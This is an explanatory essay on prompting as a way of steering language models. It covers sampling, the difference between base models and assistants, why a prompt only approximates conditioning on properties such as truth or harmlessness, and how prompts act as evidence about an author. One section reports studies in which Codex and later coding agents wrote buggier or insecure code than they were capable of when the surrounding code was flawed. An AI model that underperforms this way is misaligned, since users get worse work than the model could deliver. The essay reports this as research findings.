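# Prompting as a way to control language models, and the difficulty of conditioning them on chosen properties

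## What is a prompt, and what does a language model do with it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a run of words and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. A prompt is the text the model receives before it writes. It may be a question, an instruction, the first half of a sentence, or a forty-page contract with a request at the bottom. Prompting is fairly recent. Before it, anyone who wanted software to sort film reviews into favourable and hostile had to collect labelled reviews and train a classifier on them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, date the change to 2019, when researchers found that they could type in a question, add something like "the answer is", and let a language model fill in the rest.

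Prompting is convenient but indirect. A prompt fixes the beginning of a text, but the person who typed it usually cares about something else, such as whether the rest is true or safe to act on.

### From a prompt to a finished text

Language models read and write tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, while other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

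In the textbook's example, the prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next token "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (These figures are illustrative, since a real model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary.) The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. If it picks "all", the software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, which gives a new set of probabilities: "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and so on. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a response.

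The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt x and a continuation made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". In the example, the chance that the continuation begins "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different texts on different runs. A prompt makes some texts much more likely than others, and the user sees one sample from this distribution. The prompt is only part of what shapes the output, because from the second token onwards the model's predictions also depend on its own earlier output. An unlucky early draw can affect everything after it. People who run models can narrow the distribution by lowering a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the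 most probable token, and at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often.

Nothing in this loop is specific to questions and answers. Jurafsky and Martin attribute a model's ability to answer questions to its training text, which is full of lists of frequently asked questions, trivia tables and similar material in which answers follow questions. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", "Charles" is a very probable token, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". The model produces the right answer because it is the likely next piece of text, and produces something else when other text is likelier.

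### Base models and assistants

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions of tokens or more, much of the text taken from the web, and predicts each token from those before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more probable. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the best-known early example.

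*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) compares how GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, respond to one plain request. The prompt asked the models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the reported outputs, InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon, while GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind: explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, explain the theory of relativity, explain the big bang, explain evolution.

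GPT-3's output is reasonable as a prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says this probably happens because training text may contain lists of questions, where one question follows another. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that an untuned model given a query usually repeats the question, makes up extra ones, supplies background, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

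People who worked with base models learned to avoid the problem by writing prompts whose natural continuation was what they wanted. Starting with an instruction is risky. If "Translate English to French:" is followed by an English complaint about a hotel, a model may continue the complaint in English, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) noted in an earlier draft of their textbook. Putting the hotel review first and a cue after it works better. The cue "In short, our stay was" leads the model to give a verdict, and "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") leads it to give a summary. Jurafsky and Martin's rule for such prompts is that any reasonable continuation should accomplish the task.

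Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, removes most of the need for such tricks. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict each response from its instruction. Next they take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred, and adjust the weights to make the preferred response more probable. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The finished assistant still predicts one token at a time, but post-training has changed which tokens are probable after a request.

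### What an assistant's prompt contains

Someone who types a question into a chat window supplies only part of the prompt. Whoever deploys the model has normally written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the conversation and does not show to the user. It can be one sentence telling the model that it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, or it can be very long. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, runs to thousands of tokens and includes remarks about caring for people's well-being. The earlier turns of the conversation, if any, follow the system prompt, and the user's latest message comes last. Special markers show where each part begins.

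The network receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and it learns what the markers mean during post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. An assistant therefore has to learn to treat the deployer's instructions differently from the user's message, and it may learn this well or badly.

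A prompt can also contain worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, used it in a competition whose rules barred them from looking anything up or training the model further. To get the area of Vygozero, a Russian lake, they gave the model a sentence stating the total area of Lake Victoria in square kilometres, a matching sentence for the Bodensee, and then the words "The total area of Vygozero is". The prompt ended there, without a question, so the obvious way to continue it is with a number.

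A few examples are generally enough. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples with incorrect answers still improved a model's performance, and take this as a sign that examples mainly show what the task is and what form the answer should have. Researchers call the effect of examples in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change and it retains nothing from the examples after the conversation ends.

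### The idea of an interface

A prompt leaves the model itself untouched. There are other places to intervene:

- Developers can change the weights by fine-tuning, that is, by further training on examples or by reward.
- They can change the sampling, for instance by drawing many outputs and keeping only some of them.
- They can change the internal states, the numbers that the network computes on its way to a prediction, as activation steering does by adding a vector to them while the model runs.

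Each of these, like the prompt, is an interface, which here means a way for a person to get at what a model has learned. Calling them interfaces assumes that what a model has learned may differ from what people can get out of it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential case for taking that difference seriously in a 2020 post about GPT-3.

Wentworth began with the example of GPT-3 adding small numbers, which it did better when the prompt listed several solved sums before the unsolved one. He took this to show that the model already had the ability and that the difficulty lay in specifying the task. GPT-3 imitates human writing, he argued, so getting it to do something means writing a prompt such that human writing which began that way would probably contain the desired output. He distinguished this problem from capability, meaning how accurately the model predicts human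 writing. A bigger model trained on more text would be more capable, and it was clear how to build one, but there was no comparable recipe for getting a model to apply its capability to the task at hand.

Wentworth thought that capability was still clearly the main limit on GPT-3's usefulness in the short term, and he expected specification to become the tighter limit only later. His example was a cheap fusion generator. Even if a future model had learned enough physics to describe one, prompting it for the design would be a poor way to get it. Most existing documents that claim to contain such a design were written by cranks, so an accurate imitator of human writing would produce more crank designs, or science fiction. Another of his essays, *Alignment as Translation*, generalizes the point. A system that models the world very precisely need not divide it into the objects and categories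 that people use, so someone or something has to translate between the system's model and those categories. He called this "the prototypical interface problem" and regarded it as the central problem of alignment.

Some readers objected to the GPT-3 post. One doubted that GPT-3 had any internal procedure for addition that a prompt could reach. Wentworth granted that it could not add long numbers but maintained that it added one- and two-digit numbers well enough. Another reader thought Wentworth had mistaken a detail of OpenAI's product for a deep problem. In this reader's view, GPT-3 completed text because OpenAI had chosen to sell that service, and a few months of engineering with examples and user feedback could produce something much easier to direct. A third guessed that OpenAI would find a far better interface within the year.

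That last guess was about right. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model in January 2022, after testing it in beta for more than a year. OpenAI's paper on the method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), agrees with Wentworth's diagnosis. It starts from the observation that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following a user's intent. But the remedy took fewer resources than his post might suggest. The people OpenAI hired to judge responses preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

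Later work suggests why so little training had such a large effect. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a standard set of instructions. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. After it was trained on good responses alone, without the instructions they answered, it won 43.3%, where 50% would be parity. This training cannot have taught the model which response goes with which instruction, so most of that must already have been present in the base model, which is roughly what Wentworth had claimed about addition.

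So a plain request now usually gets a plain answer, and the moon-landing example is out of date. But post-training does not necessarily make everything a base model learned accessible. Khalil and Mourad entered the 27-billion-weight base version of Google's Gemma 3 in their competition, and it scored 0.684 for recalling facts. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface, although they had given it a detailed prompt, worked examples and an extra round of yes-or-no checks. The wording of the prompt does not explain the gap, because on a trial set of 100 questions about areas, the base model got 88% right and the tuned one 58% even when both had unfinished sentences to complete.

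Khalil and Mourad write that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but their evidence does not quite show this. They drew between 8 and 12 samples for each wording of a question, and an answer missing from a dozen samples may be gone from the weights or may only have become improbable. The size of the loss also depends on the model, since two of the four pairs they tried lost only 8 percentage points on the same questions. Still, in this 2026 case the more convenient interface gave access to less knowledge.

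This raises two questions. How tightly does a prompt constrain what a model writes, when people want the output to have a property such as truth or harmlessness but control only the text at the beginning? And if it constrains the output only loosely, how far can people rely on prompts to use a model's learned knowledge safely, especially when they could not easily tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one?

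## What is conditioning on a property, and why can a prompt only approximate it?

Conditioning on a property means dropping every case that lacks it and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining cases so that they add up to one. For example, a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six, but conditioning on the throw being even raises that chance to one in three.

People who want a language model's output to be harmless or cheerful usually want something like conditioning. They want the range of texts the model would have written anyway, without those that lack the property. A prompt does condition the model in a sense, but on something other than the property.

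### Prompts as a special case

Adam Jermyn, an AI alignment researcher, described a language model as a probability distribution π(x) over whole texts, where x is a sequence of tokens that fills the model's context window (the longest stretch of text it can process at once). A condition c is any statement that is true or false of such a text. Conditioning the model on c gives a new distribution:

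π(x | c) = π(x) / P(c) if c is true of x, and 0 otherwise

P(c) is the total probability of the texts that satisfy the condition. Dividing by it scales up the probability of each of these texts by the same factor, so a text that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) treats preserving these ratios as the difference between conditioning and merely forcing the output to obey a rule. A program that printed the same inoffensive sentence every time would obey a rule against profanity but lose the variety of the model's clean texts.

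Jermyn describes a prompt as a condition that fixes certain tokens. For example, a prompt can require a text to begin "Mary had a little" and let the model write the rest. He listed three conditions that fixing tokens cannot express: that people would rate the text as positive, that it never involves violence, and that it contains a valid chess game. Two valid chess games can differ in every move, so no string appears in every valid game without also appearing in some invalid ones.

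Jermyn's definition of a prompt is slightly too broad. He also counted the condition that the last three words are "happily ever after" as a prompt, and said that sampling is easy whatever the prompt. For a model that writes from left to right, this is true only of prompts that fix the beginning of the text. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that filling the gap between a fixed opening and a fixed ending with the correct probabilities is computationally intractable in general. The difficulty depends on how early in the text the condition is settled, so some conditions that fix no particular token are also easy. For example, to make the first two tokens identical (another of Jermyn's conditions), software can redraw the pair until they match and then continue as usual.

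### Tokens, texts and sources

Someone writing a prompt may want to fix particular tokens, such as the title of a report. They may also want the text to have a property that a reader could check in the finished output, such as containing no violence or having twelve syllables in every line. Or they may want a property of the source, meaning the person or process that produced the text, such as the author being honest or being a chemist. An honest author and a dishonest one can write the same sentence, so a reader can't determine a property of the source with certainty from the output alone. Truth is harder to classify, because readers can check it only if they know the facts. Otherwise, they have to judge the source.

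Some statistical models let a user set such a condition directly. For example, a small model of drug reviews might have variables for whether the author is honest, whether the drug is safe, and what the review says. Its builder specifies how these variables depend on one another. A user can then set "author is honest" to true and use the rules of probability to compute the resulting distribution of reviews. A language model's variables are all tokens (the first token, the second token and so on), so it has no variable for the author's honesty.

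Suppose that half of all reviewers are honest, and that 60% of reviews call a certain drug safe. Honest and dishonest reviewers might both call it safe 60% of the time, or honest reviewers might do so 20% of the time and dishonest ones always. A model that predicted the reviews perfectly would give the same probabilities in either case, so its probabilities for these reviews don't determine what an honest reviewer would write.

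Longer texts reveal more about whether their author is truthful, because an author who misleads in one sentence is more likely to mislead in the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies this regularity with simple artificial texts. Each training text states one attribute for each of two subjects, and in a small fraction of the texts random attributes replace the correct ones. A model can predict the second attribute better if it first infers from the first pair whether the text is truthful. The paper reports that this set-up reproduces a pattern found in large models, whose internal states for true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a simple boundary. So something like an honesty variable can form inside a language model, but the model infers its value from the text, and the user can't set it directly.

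Two proposals would give users such variables by training models differently. The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* argues that base models know a great deal about the world and lack only the "handles" that would let people get at it. It suggests labelling training texts with their author, date, topic and type, so that a user could ask for a news article from 2030 by setting two labels. (The essay concedes that a model with no training text from 2030 might still draw on science fiction.)

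Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and propose a system that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements and distinguishes "someone claimed x" from x itself. An ordinary web page would enter the training data as a record that somebody made a claim, and a user could then ask how likely the claim is to be true. The paper lists requirements for the part that sorts raw text into claims and facts, but gives no finished algorithm. Naming a variable also does not guarantee its meaning, which Bengio and colleagues say has to come from the broader pattern of evidence.

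### The exact rule for a property of the text

A property of the text is a better-defined target, because π(x) and the condition completely determine the answer. There is also an exact rule for writing a text with that property one token at a time.

Take the text so far and some candidate for the next token. We want the probability that the model writes this token and that the finished text satisfies c. One way to get it is to start with the token, which gives π(next | so far) × P(c | so far, next). The other is to start with the condition, which gives P(c | so far) × π(next | so far, c). The two products must be equal, and dividing both by P(c | so far) gives the rule:

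π(next | so far, c) = π(next | so far) × P(c | so far, next) / P(c | so far)

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this formula to control generated text. The first factor is the probability the language model already gives each candidate token. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the property if that token comes next. The divisor is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities sum to one.

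Suppose a model is partway through writing a review, the next word will be either "good" or "bad", and the condition is that the review ends favourably.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of a favourable ending | Product | Probability given a favourable ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| bad | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 0.41, which is P(c), the share of all continuations that end favourably. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives the last column. "Good" was less likely than "bad" and is now more likely, but "bad" is still possible.

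A prompt could only approximate conditioning on a review being favourable. Someone who wanted favourable reviews might type in "good" as the next word. This condition is too weak, because one in ten of the resulting reviews would still end unfavourably. It is also too strong, because it would exclude the favourable reviews that continue with "bad", about a third of the total, including any that went on to praise the hotel after complaining of bad weather.

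### Why ordinary sampling cannot apply the rule

The table gave the chances of a favourable ending as 0.9 and 0.2, but a real model's sampling loop doesn't calculate these chances. Calculating the second factor exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that end favourably. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50 tokens still to write, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible continuations.

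This happens even with simple conditions. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) uses the example of a sentence that ends with the word "dog", and *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses a text that ends in "love". It is easy to check the last word of a finished text, but hard to know at the third word how likely the text is to end that way. The second paper adds that if a neural network has to judge the property, as it might for tone or violence, the condition no longer breaks down into parts that a program could handle one token at a time.

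In a simpler model, such as a Markov model, the next word depends only on the last few words, so a program can group all the partial texts that end in the same few words and do the sum once for each group. This shortcut doesn't work for a modern language model, because its predictions can depend on everything written so far.

Pachet and Roy prove that no general shortcut is likely to exist, even when the condition is only that the text has a certain length. Their proof uses an artificial model that writes m random zeros and ones, which stand for the truth values of m statements in a logic puzzle. If the values solve the puzzle, the text stops there. Otherwise, the model adds one more symbol and stops. Each step is quick to compute, but the probability that the text is exactly m symbols long equals the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. Anyone who could calculate that probability exactly could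 therefore count the solutions to any puzzle of this type, which is a #P-hard problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

This result concerns the worst case and uses a contrived model. It doesn't rule out good approximations for ordinary text, and a trained network may well learn to predict where a sentence is going. Pachet and Roy accept that language models often come close to a requested rhyme or metre. They point out that the failures tend to be near misses, such as a line with one syllable too many, as one would expect from a system that approximates the rule. They add that even when a model produces valid lines, nobody generally knows which other valid lines it can no longer produce, or whether the ones it does produce appear with the right frequency.

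Researchers are actively working on ways to approximate the second factor. Yang and Klein trained small separate predictors to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one would have the property. In one test, the program had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear" with a rhyming line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, writing "clear" would have put the rhyme too early, but the program wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes getting the estimates from a simpler model that mimics the large one, because the sum is feasible to compute in the simpler model.

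Forbidding bad tokens as they come up, without making the estimate, can guarantee the property and still give the wrong distribution. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows this for a rule that bans the word "bad". As an invented example, suppose a two-word verdict starts with "not" or "very", each with probability 0.5. After "not", the model writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%; after "very", the figures are reversed. Among the verdicts without "bad", "not good" should then make up 10% and "very good" 90%. But a program that only removes "bad" from the options at the second word has already written "not" half the time and must then write "good", so "not good" makes up 50% of its verdicts.

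Local checks can also lead to a dead end. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five letters, applied to a sentence that has reached "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far obeys the rule, but there is no sensible way to continue the sentence without breaking it.

### Discarding failures

Rejection sampling is a simple way to condition any language model exactly. The model generates a complete text, and a program checks it for the property. If the property is missing, the program discards the text and the model starts again. The texts that pass follow π(x | c) exactly, because the check removes the failures without changing the relative frequencies of the successes. This avoids calculating the second factor, since the check comes after the text is finished.

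The drawback of discarding texts is the number of attempts it can take. If a share P(c) of the model's texts have the property, it takes 1/P(c) attempts on average to get one. For the invented review, that is only about 2.4 attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a harder case, in which the output had to follow a formal grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, did so, or one in every 250. If one text in a million has the property, it takes a million attempts on average to get one, and there is a 37% chance that a million attempts will produce none.

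A prompt can reduce the number of outputs a filter has to discard by making the property more common. Few children's stories contain much violence, so if the prompt asks for a children's story, the filter has little to remove. But the result is a sample of non-violent children's stories, which doesn't help someone who wanted non-violent war reporting.

Discarding failures also requires a reliable check. If one text in a million has the property and the checker wrongly passes one bad text in a thousand, about a thousand bad texts will pass for every good one. The procedure conditions on passing the check, rather than on the property itself. This makes no difference for a chess game, because a program can verify every move. It also makes no difference for positive sentiment as Jermyn defined it, by how people would rate the text, because the raters' verdict is the property. Checking for violence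 requires judgement about borderline cases, and checking whether a scientific claim is true may require an experiment. No check on the text can establish that its author was honest, so the procedure cannot condition on properties of the source, only on signs of them in the text.

### Conditions that are easy to state and hard to sample

Even a perfect check for a property is sometimes not enough to produce a text that has it. Jermyn's example is a text that begins with the factorisation of a large composite number. The number has to be named in advance, since anybody can pick two primes and multiply them. Confirming that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors takes some trial and error. For a 600-digit number with two 300-digit prime factors, a computer can still confirm the factorisation at once, but there is no publicly known way to find the factors on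 an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

The condition is clear, and a text that satisfies it exists. But a model that guessed the digits of one factor at random would succeed roughly once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so generating texts and discarding the failures would in practice never finish. The exact rule doesn't help either, because at each step the rule's second factor is zero for any digit that leads away from the answer, and anyone who could calculate it could read off the number's factors digit by digit. Any procedure that reliably produced such texts, whether prompting, filtering or further training, would be a method of factoring large numbers.

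More control over the model would not help here, because the model doesn't have the answer. In Wentworth's terms, this is a capability limit. His cheap fusion generator may be a similar but worse case, because nobody could confirm that the design works by reading it.

### What a written request does instead

Most people who want a property ask for it in the prompt, for example "Write a story without violence", and a modern assistant usually complies. The request is a few tokens at the start of the text, and the model samples from π(x | the text opens with this request), which is always easy to do. The user wanted a sample from π(x | nothing violent happens in x), but sampling does not include a check that the output has this property. How close the two distributions are depends on what the model has learned about the texts that follow such requests.

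Prompts can come quite close to conditioning on a property. Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, needed example sentences for research on verb meanings. They gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a line introducing an example sentence that contains the verb "hit" in the sense of "strike". They describe this line as simply a string that the model could have generated itself. The continuations included "He hit the ball out of the park" and "John hit me on the head", both of which use the right sense. In their informal judgement, the approach works surprisingly well for simple conditions on meaning. They had more trouble with conditions on grammar, such as allowing only plain subject-verb-object sentences without additions like "on the head". They found it hard to say in general how to write such a requirement into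 a prompt, so they directly restricted which tokens the model could generate.

Properties of the source, such as its author and date, raise the same problem. A user can name them in a header and let the model continue, but *Taking LLMs Seriously* objects that a base model will also draw inferences from the header's layout and omissions, which makes the effect hard to know. The labels the essay recommends carry a similar risk. If most of the labelled authors in the training data wrote academic papers, naming any author might make the prose more academic.

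In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested how well seven current models handle a condition about a source when it is stated in words. Potash gave the models short sets of records, such as how often a news source's past reports had been right. In separate conversations, Potash asked each model how probable a claim was, how probable it was that the source was careful, and how probable the claim would be if the source were careful, or careless. By the laws of probability, the answers for the two kinds of source, weighted by how likely each kind is, should average out to the first answer. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between that weighted average and the first answer averaged less than 2 percentage points across all question types in the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did noticeably worse, especially on claims made up of several linked parts.

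So the best models can treat "suppose the source is careful" much as a probabilistic model treats a named variable, at least when asked to report a number based on a few records. Potash did not test the more demanding task of writing a whole text with the frequencies a careful source would produce.

Potash also tested three wordings of some of the questions, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The gaps typically shifted by the equivalent of about 4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 15 for Claude Haiku 5.5 near an even chance, though part of this may be sampling randomness. Exact conditioning does not depend on wording. "Without violence" and "with nothing violent in it" describe the same set of texts, so π(x | c) is the same for both. As prompts they are different tokens, and if they lead to different distributions, at most one of them can be the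 distribution the user wanted.

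## How does a model interpret a description of what is wanted?

A base model uses the start of a text as evidence about what kind of document it is and who probably wrote it, and continues the text accordingly. It does this even when the prompt describes the output that somebody wants. If a text opens with "This answer is by a leading expert on snake venom", the model continues it the way texts with such openings usually continue, which depends on who writes them.

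### How much a label is worth

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 texts about snake venom, real experts wrote 100. The label "by a leading expert" appears on 90% of those texts and on 1% of the others.

| Author | Texts | Texts with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 90 |
| Anyone else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Experts wrote 90 of the 1,089 labelled texts, which is about 8%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

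P(expert | label) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The label makes an expert author more than eighty times as likely. But experts were so rare to begin with that a model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would still imitate a non-expert in about 92 out of 100 continuations. As with Wentworth's crank fusion designs, a more capable model would not help.

The figure is low almost entirely because non-experts also use the label. If every expert used it, the figure would rise only to 9%. If one non-expert in 10,000 used it, instead of one in 100, the figure would be 90%. So a good prompt for a base model contains something that non-experts hardly ever write. Suppose the label is followed by a technical paragraph of a kind found in half of the experts' labelled texts and 1% of the non-experts'. That leaves 45 expert texts and about 10 others, so the chance of an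 expert author is now 82%. But a person who needs an expert's answer may not be able to write such a paragraph. A grander label, such as "the greatest expert who ever lived", is easier to write but may be worse evidence, because few real experts describe themselves that way.

The post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* treats a generative model as a source of possible worlds that returns those satisfying a condition, weighted by how likely they are. In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner said he had taken this to mean conditioning on a feature of the model's internal picture of the world, and that a prompt such as "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher" differs from that in important ways. The post's author replied that the post had meant prompting. In the invented collection, conditioning on the author being an expert would keep exactly 100 texts,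 including the 10 that carry no label, while conditioning on the label would keep 1,089 texts, most of them not by experts.

### Learning from examples as inference

The same idea underlies a well-known theory of why worked examples in a prompt help. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. A list of countries and capitals usually goes on being a list of countries and capitals. A model that works out this hidden "concept" from the first few lines will predict the later lines better, so training rewards it for doing so. When a prompt reads "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Kenya:", the model applies the same skill to the examples. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts c that might lie behind the prompt, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes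 it:

P(next | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(next | prompt, c)

Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on artificial text. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, although nobody had trained them to do that. Like large models, they were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. The theory can also explain why examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, since an example that gives the wrong capital is still good evidence that the task is naming capitals.

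Later work on small networks has mostly supported this account. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that the behaviour of networks trained on mixtures of tasks matched the best possible Bayesian strategies in three settings. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that uncertainty about which task the prompt contains limits how well a model can do, no matter how thoroughly it was trained.

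The main objection to the view that language models learn from context in a Bayesian way comes from a test summarised in *AutoElicit* (2024). Suppose a large language model reads a series of coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. It then generates a toss itself, adds it to the series and makes a new forecast. If the model is Bayesian, the new forecast may be higher or lower, but its average over the tosses the model might have generated must still be 0.7, because the model's own guess gives it no new information about the coin. This requirement is called the martingale property. The researchers found that language models violate it and concluded that their learning from context is not Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes the middle position that the Bayesian description fits a model's average behaviour but not each individual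 case.

This dispute matters less for prompting than it might seem, because the argument about the expert label does not depend on the model doing exact arithmetic. It assumes only that the model's output shifts towards whatever kind of author the prompt makes more likely, which researchers can test more directly.

### Sloppy code

If a prompt is evidence about its author, then careless text in the prompt should lead to careless output, even from a model that can do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a test of this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The researchers told Codex to write correct code and varied the quality of the code in the prompt. Codex wrote more bugs when that code was subtly buggy than when it was high-quality. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, since it could have written better code and the prompt asked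 for it. They thought it unlikely that Codex's unfamiliarity with buggy code was a large factor, because the bugs were of common types, such as counting one step too many, and the public code in the training data contains plenty of them.

Later work found larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had four models finish half-written functions. On one set of problems, they succeeded 41.1–54.9% of the time when the first half was sound and 0.5–3.1% of the time when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no first half at all, succeeding 3.9–9.3% of the time. A potential bug would make the task harder for a skilled programmer too, because the finished function has to work despite it. The paper suggests two explanations, neither of which involves a judgement about who wrote the code: the models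 may have overlooked the small change that created the potential bug and carried on as usual, or they may have been unable to work around it.

A model may also repeat a bug because it memorized the bug in training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on lines of code where bugs had occurred before, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models reproduced buggy versions more often than fixed ones, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version.

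A fairer test puts the flaws in separate code that the new code doesn't depend on. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI-written code, did this with 200 functions covering 75 types of security flaw. Some prompts showed the flawed version of a function, and others showed the repaired version. Across six models, the flawed examples raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0–5.5%, which was not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) has a stronger design, comparing agents working in versions of the same code base in which the related code is secure, insecure or missing. It concludes that agents propagate vulnerabilities.

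Recent results disagree about how much the Codex effect persists. Even where it persists, copying the surrounding code is weak evidence that a model has inferred a bad author. A programmer who joins a project is supposed to follow its existing patterns, and a model trained to be a good assistant may do the same.

### Weak chess openings

Chess gives a cleaner test, because players have ratings and their games have results. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two small models trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received the games only as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character, without being given the rules or rewarded for winning. The larger model still scored 69.6% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program,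 with draws counting as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%.

One explanation is that random moves look like a beginner's play, so a model that accurately predicts the rest of the game will play like a beginner. Karvonen checked this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. He trained it to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. On ordinary games it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe on the trained model classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill.

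He also changed the model's internal states directly. He averaged them over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the states while the model played. This raised the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% when games began from the normal starting position. The change therefore helped mostly when the opening had made the players look weak.

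Adding the vector recovered about half of the performance lost to the random openings. The other half may reflect positions that were rare or absent in the model's training data. The probe's 99.4% result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had to choose between "low" and "high", and a game with 20 random moves doesn't look much like either. But the intervention shows that the model could play considerably better than its prompt led it to. It also illustrates Steiner's distinction, because the opening moves are evidence from which the model estimates skill, whereas the vector changes something close to the estimate itself. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops this comparison into a single Bayesian model of both examples in a prompt and vectors added to the internal states.

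### Answering as of an earlier date

People who study forecasting want to test models on past events, whose outcomes are known, but those outcomes are often in the models' training data. So they tell the model to answer as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date.

This prompt is poor evidence that the text was written in 2018, because people writing then did not begin by announcing that they knew nothing about 2019. A sentence like that comes from someone writing later who is pretending not to know, and people who do this tend to reveal what they know by accident. However, the models in these tests were assistants, so their training in following instructions might have overcome the problem.

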